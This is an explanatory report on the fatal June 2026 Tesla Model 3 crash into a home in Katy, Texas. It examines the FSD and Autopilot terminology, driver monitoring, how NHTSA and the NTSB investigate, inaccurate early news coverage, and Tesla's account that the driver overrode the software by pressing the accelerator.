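# The June 2026 Tesla crash into a home in Katy, Texas, and its investigations

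## Tesla's driver-assistance software and the agencies that investigate crashes

On the evening of 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, near Houston, and crashed into a brick house at more than 70 mph. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was in a front room. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, who was working for the delivery service DoorDash, told investigators that the car had been driving itself. Prosecutors later charged him with manslaughter. In July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that determines the probable cause of crashes, published its first account of the evidence, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). According to the report, Butler switched on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

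Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. The software does most of the driving, but the person behind the wheel remains responsible for it. Much of the argument about the Katy crash concerns this arrangement.

### Level 2 and the driverless car

The car industry classifies driving automation on a six-level scale, J3016, which the engineering standards body SAE International launched in 2014. The table below combines two plain-language versions of the scale. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is a handout from a public education campaign, and *Levels of Automation* is a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can investigate vehicle defects and order recalls.

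| Level | What the system does | Who is driving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | The person | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed, continuously | The person | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed continuously | The person | Lane centering with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | The system, until it requests a takeover | Traffic jam chauffeur |
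| 4 | Drives within limited areas | The system | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The system | The same taxi without the limits |

FSD is a Level 2 system, and Tesla classifies it that way. According to the PAVE handout, a person using a Level 2 system is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". At Level 4, by contrast, a person in the driver's seat is a passenger, and the car may have no pedals.

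The levels describe who is responsible for the driving and are a poor guide to how well a system drives. A system that can complete a whole trip without help is still Level 2 if its maker requires a person to supervise it. Tesla works on both supervised and driverless systems. Fortune (2026) reported in the week of the crash that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was rolling out robotaxis in several US cities and planned to let owners add their own cars to the fleet, using the same system. Butler's Model 3 was not part of any such service. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* describes the features in cars now on sale to consumers as "designed to support, not replace, an attentive driver".

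SAE's scale is an industry convention, however, and does not by itself settle who is legally at fault when a Level 2 car crashes.

### Autopilot and FSD on a delivery trip

Autopilot, in the narrow sense, is Tesla's older and simpler package. Tesla's *About Autopilot*, an earlier edition of the Model 3 manual, describes its two main parts. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intended both for multi-lane roads with clear markings. A driver could still turn on Autosteer on a residential street, but the software then capped the speed at 5 mph above the limit. An additional feature could stop the car at traffic lights and stop signs. Autopilot could not follow a route through a neighborhood, so the driver made the turns.

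FSD also follows a route to a destination. On a delivery, for example, the driver enters the customer's address on the touchscreen, then presses a scroll button on the steering wheel or taps "Start Self-Driving". If the car is in Park, the software shifts it into Drive or Reverse and pulls out of the space. Cameras on all four sides send images to a computer in the car, which runs neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to model the surroundings and choose a path. The speed depends on the posted limit, surrounding traffic and a profile the driver picks, from "Sloth", which stays at or below the limit, to "Mad Max", the fastest.

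At a stop sign, the software slows the car, stops it and then continues through the intersection. In the current manual chapter, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla warns that in rare cases the car may not stop for a sign or may not start again afterward, and it tells drivers never to depend on the software's judgment at an intersection. If the car hesitates, the driver can press the accelerator lightly to help it continue.

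When the route includes a turn, the software starts it without requiring the driver to confirm. The driver can use the turn signal to request a different turn or lane, but this may not cancel a maneuver that has already started. At the destination, the car parks or pulls over to the curb, depending on what the driver chose earlier, and shifts into Park.

Investigators found that Butler had used FSD to reach several DoorDash stops without trouble earlier that day, according to court records described in *Driver overrode Tesla's autopilot seconds before crashing into Katy-area home, killing woman* (2026), from the local television station ABC13.

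The driver can cancel FSD by braking, pressing the scroll button or taking over the steering. Pressing the accelerator overrides the software's choice of speed, but Tesla does not list it as a way to cancel FSD.

The difference between the two products matters for the Katy crash because Tesla expressly permits FSD on residential streets but did not intend Autopilot for them. If Butler had been using Autopilot, a critic could have asked why the car allowed it on that kind of road.

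### Why people say "Autopilot"

Tesla has renamed these products several times, partly because regulators objected to what the names implied. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, objected to advertising that began in May 2021. Tesla was then selling "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although no Tesla on sale could do that. The DMV filed formal accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". InsideEVs, a news site on electric cars, reported at the time that Tesla had announced the change only in its software notes.

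Tesla kept using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing for longer. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that the term was misleading and gave Tesla 60 days to act or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer license. Tesla had dropped the term by 17 February 2026, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

Tesla then changed the names in the cars themselves. Its release notes for a software version dated 28 February, reproduced by the tracking site Tessie in *Version 2026.2.9* (2026), list an "Autopilot Naming Update" that changed "Navigate on Autopilot" to "Navigate on Autosteer". Tesla said the update changed only the names, not how the features behave. A follow-up version, 2026.2.9.6, replaced "Autopilot" with "Self-Driving" on the screen, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update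 with MLIR rewrite*. Tesla also rewrote its manual, where *About Self-Driving* opens with the same sentence as the older Autopilot page, except for the name.

Until these changes, Tesla's materials used "Autopilot" both for the simpler package and as the umbrella term for all its driver-assistance features, including FSD. The older manual page listed FSD among the "Autopilot features". As late as February 2026, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a support page for US owners, directed them to a menu called "Autopilot" to turn FSD on. A driver who told a police officer four months later that his car was "on autopilot" may have meant FSD, in keeping with Tesla's usage.

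Early reports of the Katy crash used different terms for the car's driver-assistance software. On the first night, the Harris County Precinct 5 Constable's Office, a local police force, said the driver had reported having the Tesla on autopilot, according to ABC13's *Woman killed, driver injured after Tesla crashes through Katy-area home, HCSO says* (2026). The Harris County Sheriff's Office used a more careful phrase, "an automated driving assistance system". The technology site Engadget quoted that phrase but used "autopilot" in its headline, *Tesla in autopilot crashed into Texas home, killing one* (Chen, 2026). ABC News also first wrote "autopilot mode", then changed its headline to *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026), with a note that the editors had updated it for clarity. Electrek, which covers electric vehicles, pointed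 out that neither police force had specified which product the driver meant.

Even the court records from early July use both terms for the same trip. In its report of 15 July, the NTSB identified the system as FSD (Supervised).

### How the car checks on the driver

A system that needs supervision must have some way to check that someone is supervising it. *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash*, a legal scholar's commentary on the Katy case from Marquette Law School, explains that people get bored when they only have to watch, and come to trust the machine too much. Specialists call this problem automation complacency.

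In mid-2026 Tesla monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera, which is active whenever FSD is engaged and can't be turned off by the driver. Tesla says the camera works through sunglasses. If the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, a warning appears on the touchscreen and clears once the driver looks back. A handheld phone also triggers a reminder. If the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the screen periodically displays a request to apply slight force to the steering wheel.

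A driver who keeps ignoring these prompts gets escalating warnings. After that the software disables itself for the rest of the drive, and if the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and pulls over. Tesla calls each lockout a "strikeout". Five strikeouts suspend FSD for a week, though Tesla removes one after three and a half days without a new one.

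These rules are looser than the older ones in one respect. On its earlier Autopilot page, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but the page that replaced it omits this instruction. Tesla does not appear to have tightened the rules in response to the crash. The August 2026 edition of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for Mexico has the same checks and penalties.

No federal standard sets how well driver monitoring must work. The NTSB has urged NHTSA to write one. It wants systems that add up many short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Both the existing and the proposed checks concern attention. Tesla's description of its existing checks mentions the driver's eyes and hands but not the feet, which the evidence in the Katy case points to.

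### Who investigates, and with what power

Four kinds of public body have a part in the Katy case, and they are not trying to answer the same question.

The sheriff and the prosecutor investigate whether a person committed a crime. Sheriff's investigators examined the car and reported within four days that they had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction, according to ABC13's *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother* (2026). They also downloaded the crash data and obtained Butler's consent to search his phone. Police can make an arrest on such evidence, but prosecutors must then prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. A verdict would decide only whether Butler is criminally guilty, not whether the software failed or Tesla designed it well.

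NHTSA focuses on the vehicle. "NHTSA is a safety agency, not a criminal investigation agency," an NHTSA speaker told a police audience, Police1 reported. Three days after the crash, the agency opened a special crash investigation, a detailed engineering study of a single crash. NHTSA conducts more than 100 of these a year and describes the results as anecdotal, according to its *Special Crash Investigations*. Opening one therefore does not imply that the agency suspects a defect. Over the past decade, 46 of them have concerned Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*.

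To establish a defect, NHTSA needs a separate defect investigation, which covers a whole group of vehicles and can draw on the single-crash studies, as NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains. Investigators determine whether a flaw poses an unreasonable risk to safety. If it does, federal law lets the agency require a recall. Manufacturers start many recalls voluntarily, but NHTSA can go to court to force one.

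The NTSB investigates crashes to find their probable cause and ways to prevent similar ones. It leaves criminal investigations to the police and generally aims to finish its own within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. It also brings in outside organizations as "parties" to contribute information and expertise. In the Katy investigation, the parties are the sheriff's office and Tesla, whose own product is under investigation.

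The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them, according to a presentation by Hart, a former chairman. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. The NTSB rates the response so far as acceptable, but in April 2026 it still listed the recommendation as open.

Civil courts decide who must pay damages. Avila's daughter and son-in-law have sued Tesla and Butler, and their case will proceed largely independently of the NTSB's investigation. Federal law bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a suit for damages over the same accident, so jurors would not see the NTSB's finding of probable cause.

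A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash, which a criminal court does not need to do. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had his foot on the accelerator while using Autopilot. The jury still held Tesla 33% responsible, and the company faced $42 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School. Tesla has appealed.

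## The crash and the opening of the NHTSA investigation, 19 to 22 June 2026

At about 8:03 p.m. on Friday, 19 June, in daylight and clear weather, Butler's 2025 Model 3 was traveling east on Rose Hollow Lane, a two-lane residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at Blooming Park Lane, where eastbound drivers have to turn right. The car instead went straight through the intersection, partly entered a driveway and hit the house beyond. The NTSB published this description in July, drawing on security camera footage. In the first three days, the only public information was statements from two police forces, accounts from neighbors and relatives, and some video.

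### Witnesses and video

A neighbor at a child's birthday party saw "a car flying by down the street" at what looked like 60 to 70 mph, then heard it hit the curb, according to *Harris County woman killed after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home, investigators say* (2026) by KPRC, a Houston television station. Another witness said the Tesla appeared to go airborne before it reached the house. A third said the driver seemed to be screaming.

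Data from the car later supported the neighbor's estimate, showing a speed above 70 mph. At that speed a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy as at 30 mph, which helps explain how it got through a brick wall. The scream suggests that Butler was conscious and frightened, but he would have been frightened whether the software or his own foot had sped up the car.

A front-door camera recorded the crash, and the footage drew wide attention, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency* (2026). The Houston station KHOU obtained video of the car crossing the front lawn at high speed and ramming into a front room. The next shot shows the car inside the house, among crumbled plaster, split beams and pieces of furniture, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens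 special probe* (2026). Footage from outside the car could establish its path and roughly its speed, but not which pedal Butler was pressing or what was on the touchscreen.

### Martha Avila and her family

Avila had lived in the house for 11 years with her daughter, Jennifer Barbour, her son-in-law, Justin Barbour, and their three children. She looked after the children while both parents worked about 60 hours a week, the couple said in KPRC's *‘We just want answers’*. "She was the babysitter and they were safe," Jennifer Barbour said. None of the children had ever gone to daycare.

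The car came through the wall of the children's playroom. Justin Barbour had just been cooking dinner and had stepped away to turn off his computer. The children often used the playroom but were not in it, which he called "an absolute miracle". Sheriff Ed Gonzalez wrote on Facebook that the car struck Avila and pinned her, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Driver Who Plowed Into Texas Home Was Allegedly Using ‘Autopilot’ Feature*. A helicopter took her to a hospital, where she died. Butler also went to a hospital, with minor injuries.

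The damage left the family without a home, so they moved into hotels and began working through insurance claims. Some of the children's belongings still lay outside the house. An online fundraiser had raised more than $27,000 by Monday, 22 June, according to Houston Public Media's *Houston law firm says it plans to sue Tesla* (2026). The family planned to hold the funeral in the Los Angeles area, where they came from. Jennifer Barbour told KPRC, "I hope they investigate because we want answers."

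Several details in the early coverage were wrong or confusing:

- **The date.** KPRC first placed the crash on "Friday, June 20th". That Friday was 19 June, the date the sheriff and the NTSB give.
- **Avila's age.** ABC13 gave it as 71 in its report of 23 June. The sheriff gave it as 76, and repeated that figure when he announced Butler's arrest in July, as quoted in KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026).
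- **The address.** The constable's office located the crash in the 21300 block of Rose Hollow Lane, and the sheriff in the 1900 block of Blooming Park Lane. Both describe the same corner. The car was traveling on the first street, and the house stands on the second.
- **Whose home it was.** The fundraising page described Avila as being at a relative's home, which could suggest that she was visiting. She lived there.

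### What Butler told the police

The sheriff's office said in a written statement that Butler reported driving "with an automated driving assistance system engaged at the time of the crash". It said he "failed to drive in a single lane", left the road and struck the house. The office added that he showed no signs of intoxication and was cooperating.

Hemingway and Pereira reported that Butler faced no charges as of Saturday afternoon. The sheriff's office said it would present its evidence to the district attorney, who would decide whether to charge him. Houston Public Media withheld Butler's name because he had not been charged, although other outlets had already published it.

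Only Butler made the claim about the software, and he had an obvious interest in how investigators explained the crash. KPRC pointed out that investigators would need data from the car to check his claim. Sergeant Alex Turman of the sheriff's office told ABC13, "We're still evaluating what caused that car to fail to control its speed."

Butler's first statement may have been accurate but misleading about the crash. It did not identify the product or establish who was controlling the speed, because a driver can override the software while it remains engaged, as Butler appears to have done.

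### How the claim became "on Autopilot"

The constable said "autopilot", and the sheriff used a more general phrase. Many news organizations chose "autopilot", the shorter and more familiar term, for their headlines.

Some news reports mixed the terms. *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026), the first version of the ABC News story, used "autopilot mode" in its headline, "self-driving mode" in its opening sentence and the sheriff's phrase in the next paragraph. A reader could have taken these for three different things. KPRC's headline did not mention Autopilot, and the line beneath it attributed the claim to the driver, but the story's web address still contains the words "allegedly on autopilot".

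Other outlets dropped the qualification. The summary of *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home* (Popa, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web, presented the use of Autopilot as established. In *Tesla in autopilot mode left roadway and crashed into home*, for Fox News, Hoyos (2026) attributed the term to a press release from the sheriff's office, although the statement that other outlets quoted used the more general wording. Hoyos also wrote of "a rogue Tesla", which implies that the car had acted against its driver, though neither police force had reported that.

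Some reports that avoided the word "Autopilot" were still imprecise. The Associated Press story opened with "a Tesla using an automated driving feature" and only later explained that this was the driver's account and that the feature's role, if any, was unclear. Jangadost wrote in *US Safety Regulator Investigates Fatal Texas Crash Involving Tesla Vehicle* that the car's "automated driving system" may have been engaged, but NHTSA reserves that term for Levels 3 to 5, and FSD is Level 2.

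Gizmodo was more careful, putting "Autopilot" in quotation marks, using "allegedly" in the headline and telling readers that nobody yet knew which Tesla feature had been on. But it also wrote that the car had allegedly "drifted off the roadway", when the car had gone straight ahead where the street ended.

Presenting the driver's claim as fact was a more serious mistake than using the wrong product name, which was understandable because Tesla uses the names loosely itself. Many people read in a headline that the car was driving itself before investigators had established what the software was doing.

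### NHTSA's decision

NHTSA opened its special crash investigation on Monday, 22 June. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and the agency then confirmed it by email without giving details, according to Claims Journal. The Associated Press called the investigation significant because Musk considers the technology key to Tesla's future.

That explains why investors might care, but NHTSA's decision to investigate was fairly routine. The agency has investigated many earlier Tesla crashes just because it suspected driver assistance was in use, and here the driver had said it was.

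### How a special crash investigation works

NHTSA started the program in 1972. It learns of possible cases from police, insurers, vehicle owners, medical staff, manufacturers and its own defect investigators, among others. It chooses crashes relevant to its current needs, and new technology is one of its ongoing interests. Staff can select a crash as it arises or as part of a planned study of one type of crash, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025).

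NHTSA also has a more systematic source of information on driver-assistance crashes. Under an order it first issued in 2021, manufacturers must report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. These include crashes that hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow, as Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* explains. Before the order, NHTSA received timely notice of only some crashes, and the information varied by manufacturer. The Katy crash appears to meet the conditions for a report, but it was already national news, so NHTSA had little need of a report to learn of it.

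Professional crash investigators visit the site and look for skid marks and other traces that help establish where the car hit, how it moved and where it came to rest. They then find the car, photograph and measure the damage, and examine its safety systems. They also look for where the people inside struck the interior, which helps them work out how each person moved during the crash.

Tire marks could help show whether the car braked or swerved before it reached the house. A photograph that the NTSB published shows markings on the driveway, but it doesn't establish what made them.

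NHTSA says its investigators also collect any available data from a car's event data recorder, which stores speed, pedal and other readings from the seconds around a crash. The Tesla did not turn at the end of a street, so its pedal readings could matter more than any physical evidence. NHTSA also says manufacturers' cooperation is essential to the program, so its investigators, like the NTSB's, depend partly on Tesla.

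Investigators interview the people involved, or someone who can speak for them. NHTSA estimates an average of two interviews per crash, at about 20 minutes each. NHTSA also collects police reports and medical records. NHTSA (2022) describes the information collection as voluntary, and a driver who may face prosecution has good reason to decline an interview.

**Writing and publishing the report.** The finished report covers events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA publishes all of these reports after removing information that would identify the people involved. An older NHTSA notice, *Special Crash Investigations Filters*, barred staff from releasing any case data until the case was complete and had passed quality and privacy checks. NHTSA's public description of the program gives no deadline for finishing a case.

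*NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations Program Lacked Adequate Procedures in Key Program Areas* (2025), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, examined how the agency selects crashes, collects and analyzes the data, and uses the results to improve safety. The audit's three recommendations were still open when the inspector general published a broader review in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety*. The audit and its open recommendations do not show that NHTSA has mishandled the Katy case, but they are a reason not to assume that the agency will produce a thorough report.

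### Forty-six investigations or nearly fifty

The Associated Press counted 46 earlier NHTSA special investigations of Tesla crashes in a decade, including more than a dozen crashes in which at least one person died. Reuters, in a story published by The Straits Times as *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), reported "nearly 50" since 2016 and about two dozen deaths.

These figures are compatible, since 46 is nearly 50 and both news agencies covered about the same ten years. The figures for deaths differ because the Associated Press counted fatal crashes and Reuters counted people killed.

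Reuters was also more precise in describing cases in which driver assistance was "suspected" of being in use, while the Associated Press wrote as if it had been in use every time. NHTSA sometimes finds that it was not. In 2021 the agency gave Reuters a list of 30 Tesla crashes it had investigated, and had already ruled out Autopilot in three of them.

The same list suggests that the work can be slow. NHTSA had by then published reports on only two of the 30 crashes, about five years after the first case. Earlier, when the total was 28, it had described 24 as pending. InsideEVs' *NHTSA Is Currently Investigating 18 Cases Involving Autopilot* found four completed cases, one of them with Autopilot on, and noted that these investigations do not seem aimed at penalizing manufacturers. These figures are five years old, and the agency may work faster now.

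The number of special investigations is also a poor measure of how dangerous Tesla's software is. NHTSA listed 30 cases in 2021 and has added only about 16 since. The count had passed three dozen by July 2023, with 20 deaths, according to Reuters (2023). Electrek counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in manufacturers' mandatory reports, so NHTSA specially investigates a very small share of them, and it chooses those that look instructive. A slow rise in the count could reflect the agency's priorities or staffing as easily as the safety of the cars.

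A published special investigation could provide some details of a crash that the public may have few other ways to learn. Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold most of the detail in its crash reports as confidential business information. Electrek, which openly criticizes this practice, reports that Tesla has blacked out the description of events in 99.9% of the reports and the software version in nearly all of them.

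### From one crash to a recall

The results of a special crash investigation can influence other parts of NHTSA. In the best-known example, investigators gathered cases from early cars with air bags, and NHTSA credits this work with a "pivotal role" in establishing the federal standard on protecting people in a crash. The program has also examined mirrors, handrails and seat belts on school buses.

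NHTSA also uses these investigations for "early detection of alleged or potential vehicle safety defects", according to its 2025 notice. Defect investigators can in turn suggest crashes for the program to study.

Before Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall, NHTSA analyzed nearly a thousand crashes in an earlier defect investigation of the system, KPRC reported. The agency found that Autopilot did enough of the driving to make people confident in it but had weak controls on how they used it, and that this mismatch was evident in several categories of crash. NHTSA said its investigators discussed the findings with Tesla in late 2023. The recall Tesla filed on 12 December covered every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million vehicles.

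The Katy crash alone could not support such a conclusion. If the special investigation found that the software had commanded the speed or responded badly to the driver's input, defect investigators would still need to find out whether other Teslas did the same. If it found that the driver alone caused the acceleration, the case could still be useful for studying how people make that error and whether a car could prevent it.

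NHTSA appears to have published no report or update on the Katy crash as of early December 2026. The NTSB's page on the crash confirms NHTSA's special investigation but gives no findings from it. NHTSA normally keeps its data private until a case is complete, so the lack of a report doesn't indicate what it has found.

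## Tesla's account: the driver overrode the software

Tesla executives gave the company's account of the crash in two posts on X later on Monday, 22 June, the day NHTSA opened its investigation. Tesla did not respond to the Associated Press.

Musk wrote that Butler's account "makes no sense" because "FSD drives slowly through neighborhood streets and this was a high-speed crash", according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, agreed in a reply, writing that the driver "manually overrode self-driving by pressing the accelerator all the way ...". He said the car reached 73 mph and the driver still had the pedal down after the crash.

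Musk based his argument on how FSD usually behaves, and he overstated even that. The default speed profile is Sloth, but in the Mad Max profile the software routinely drives 15 to 30 mph over the limit, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*. On Rose Hollow Lane that could mean 60 mph, which is not slow but is still well below 73 mph. Public accounts of the crash do not identify the profile Butler was using. FSD's usual behavior also cannot rule out a malfunction, because a malfunction would be a departure from that behavior.

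Elluswamy's post was stronger evidence because it described what this car had recorded. But he published no data with it, and he did not say how long the driver had pressed the pedal, whether FSD was still steering or what the touchscreen displayed.

### What the accelerator does while FSD is engaged

Pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the car's speed. According to Electrek, many owners regularly press it at stop signs, because NHTSA made Tesla program FSD to stop fully and the owners find the pause too long.

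The accelerator pedal does not move when the software speeds up the car, according to *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, the Tesla manual's chapter on a simpler feature. If FSD works the same way, the software could not have produced a pedal reading of 100% by accelerating, so either something pressed the pedal or the sensor was faulty.

When the driver presses the accelerator, the software appears to keep steering. Tesla does not state this outright in its FSD chapter, but the edition for the Netherlands includes a warning that implies it. The warning says that if the driver presses the accelerator, the car may not brake for obstacles, may ignore signs and signals, and may not hold its lane in curves or turns. The warning about lanes would be odd if the pedal switched the steering off. Electrek states directly that the driver controls the speed while FSD keeps turning and navigating.

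That list of risks is missing from the same chapter in the April 2025 American edition for the Model S. There Tesla mentions only that pressing the pedal increases the speed, not that it could keep the car from braking. In its instructions for Autosteer, the lane-keeping feature, Tesla states more bluntly that the car "will not brake for detected obstacles" while the driver is applying the accelerator.

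Speed also limits how sharply a car can turn, whoever or whatever is steering. The grip needed in a turn rises with the square of the speed, so the same corner takes four times as much grip at 30 mph as at 15. At 73 mph on dry pavement, an ordinary car cannot follow a curve with a radius much below 350 feet, which is far wider than a corner on a residential street. Even if FSD was still steering at the end of Rose Hollow Lane, it could not have made the turn at anything near that speed.

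The car may also display a warning when the driver keeps pressing the accelerator. Tessie's *APP_w356_driverOverriding*, a third-party listing of Tesla alerts, gives the text as "Cruise control will not brake" and "Accelerator pedal is currently pressed". It says the alert appears after the driver has pressed the pedal for at least ten seconds and clears when the driver releases it or the feature disengages. The listing covers cruise control, and FSD may not use the same alert. If it does, Butler may never have seen it, because the final press lasted about six seconds, according to Electrek's account of the charging document.

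A driver can end an FSD session by braking, steering, pressing the scroll button, shifting out of Drive, opening a door or unbuckling the seat belt. The session also ends if automatic emergency braking activates or the software becomes unavailable, for instance because something blocks a camera. The car's speed probably did not end the session in Katy, since a driver can switch FSD on at any speed below 85 mph.

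### Engaged, overridden and disengaged

Ordinary cruise control shows the difference between overriding a system and disengaging it. Suppose a driver engages cruise control at 60 mph, then presses the accelerator to pass a truck at 70. This overrides the set speed, but the system stays engaged, and the car returns to 60 by itself when the driver lifts off. If the driver taps the brake, the system disengages, and the car keeps slowing until the driver presses the accelerator or switches cruise control back on.

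FSD also steers, so a driver can override one part of its work and leave the other running.

| State | Example on a delivery trip | Who controls speed | Who steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | FSD follows a residential street while the driver watches | Software | Software |
| Engaged, with speed overridden | The driver presses the accelerator to get away from a stop sign faster | Driver | Software |
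| Disengaged | The driver taps the brake | Driver | Driver |

Unlike pressing the accelerator, turning the wheel with enough force ends the session as well as overriding the software. It is therefore unclear from the word "override" alone whether the software stayed on.

### Was FSD on or off?

Two sites read Elluswamy's post in opposite ways. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that FSD "had already been deactivated" when the car hit the house. Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* took the post as an admission that the software was involved.

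The evidence that pressing the accelerator switched FSD off is weak. Tesla does not list it among the things that end a session, and an earlier press on Butler's trip seems not to have done so. According to the affidavit, as KPRC (2026) described it, he pressed the accelerator after the car had slowed almost to a stop, and moments later FSD signaled a left turn by itself. The technology site TechSpot reports that the affidavit describes him as "overriding the default FSD speed", which also suggests that he took over only the speed.

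Describing FSD as "on" is closer to the truth, but it could wrongly suggest that the software chose to drive at 73 mph. Elluswamy also did not say that FSD was still engaged at impact. According to court records reported in Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the car had begun to steer left when someone pressed the accelerator, and the steering wheel then started turning right. If Butler turned the wheel with enough force, he disengaged FSD at that point. If the software turned it, FSD was probably still steering. The published accounts do not establish which happened.

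Butler could have both used the software and overridden it, so his claim and Tesla's are compatible. Some reporters treated them as contradictory. Fox 26 Houston's *Tesla official says driver in deadly Katy crash overrode self-driving* (2026) described a driver who claimed to be using autopilot but "actually overrode self-driving".

The mistake recurred in July, when the NTSB published its preliminary report. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) said the agency had found that the acceleration "disabled the FSD system", and Notebookcheck wrote that the pedal "disengaged" it. The NTSB wrote that the driver "had engaged" FSD at the time of the crash and "manually overrode" it, but did not mention the software switching off.

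Whether FSD disengaged just before impact hardly matters for NHTSA's crash statistics, because the 30-second reporting rule would cover the Katy crash either way. It matters more for working out what the software was doing as the car approached the house and whether the software could still have responded.

### What the car records and who can read it

An air bag deployment or similar event triggers the event data recorder, which typically saves 30 seconds of data or less, according to *Disclaimers*, a page from an older Tesla Model S manual.

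Federal rules set a minimum for how much data a car's recorder, if it has one, must save from before a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised that minimum from five seconds at two readings per second to 20 seconds at ten readings per second. Manufacturers don't have to start complying with the new minimum until September 2028, under a schedule in the Federal Register (2026).

Butler's 2025 car therefore only had to meet the old minimum of five seconds of data, or about ten readings. At 73 mph, a car travels more than 50 feet between readings. A five-second record would also miss the start of a six-second press and everything before it, including the turn signal. Tesla may record more than the rules require.

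Owners and investigators can read the event data recorder themselves, but they need a Windows computer, cables, adapters and Tesla's retrieval program, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Made It Easier To Retrieve Event Data Recorder Information*. For recent Model 3s, Tesla gives a procedure for connecting a laptop to the car's diagnostic port, which gets the data from the car instead of from Tesla's servers.

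Other electronic modules monitor the motor, brakes and driver-assistance components, according to Tesla's *Disclaimers* for an older Model 3. The car periodically sends data to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla lists "to defend Tesla" among its possible uses of the data. It shares the data with outsiders only in certain cases, such as when the owner consents or the police officially request it.

NHTSA can demand these records. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about other FSD incidents, it asked for vehicle logs, video and recordings of the center display. It also asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation and showing whether FSD was engaged, the software's planned path, its alerts, and the driver's steering and pedal use. A similar timeline for the Katy crash could resolve much of the argument over whether FSD was on.

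Owners can get a simpler version, which Tesla calls a Vehicle Data Report. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Vehicle Data Report*, it shows whether Autosteer or FSD, cruise control and the manual brakes were in use five seconds before an incident, one second before it and when it happened. Ordinary owners may wait up to 30 days for one, according to *Tesla's Vehicle Data Report (VDR) is now available to Company Car Drivers* (Alvarez, 2026). No report for Butler's car appears to be public.

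With Butler's consent, sheriff's investigators downloaded footage from the dash camera and the car's exterior cameras. The footage is useful for checking the logs because it shows the car's movements without relying on the pedal or speed sensors.

After a significant impact, a Tesla sends the company a package of crash data called a collision snapshot. In the Florida crash behind the *Benavides* case, the car uploaded it within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025). If Butler's car did the same, Tesla had detailed data almost immediately, which may be how Elluswamy could give exact figures three days later. The Avila family's lawyers said they would seek the snapshot and analyze it themselves.

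### How far to trust Tesla's reading

Elluswamy's figures deserved to be taken seriously in June. They were specific, and Tesla knew that the sheriff's office and federal investigators could check them, so publishing a false pedal reading would have been foolish. The speed he gave also roughly matched the neighbor's estimate.

But Tesla had a strong interest in blaming the driver, and it alone chose which figures to release. Electrek described the post as the company's "own public interpretation of its own logs". Earlier, in the Florida litigation, Tesla said it lacked key data that it later acknowledged having on its servers, according to a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review.

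That history justified an independent download of the data, although it was not evidence that the Katy figures were wrong. If the post was misleading, the more likely reason was that Tesla had published accurate numbers but left out less favorable ones. The unpublished logs could show, for example, that the software made a strange maneuver just before the driver pressed the pedal.

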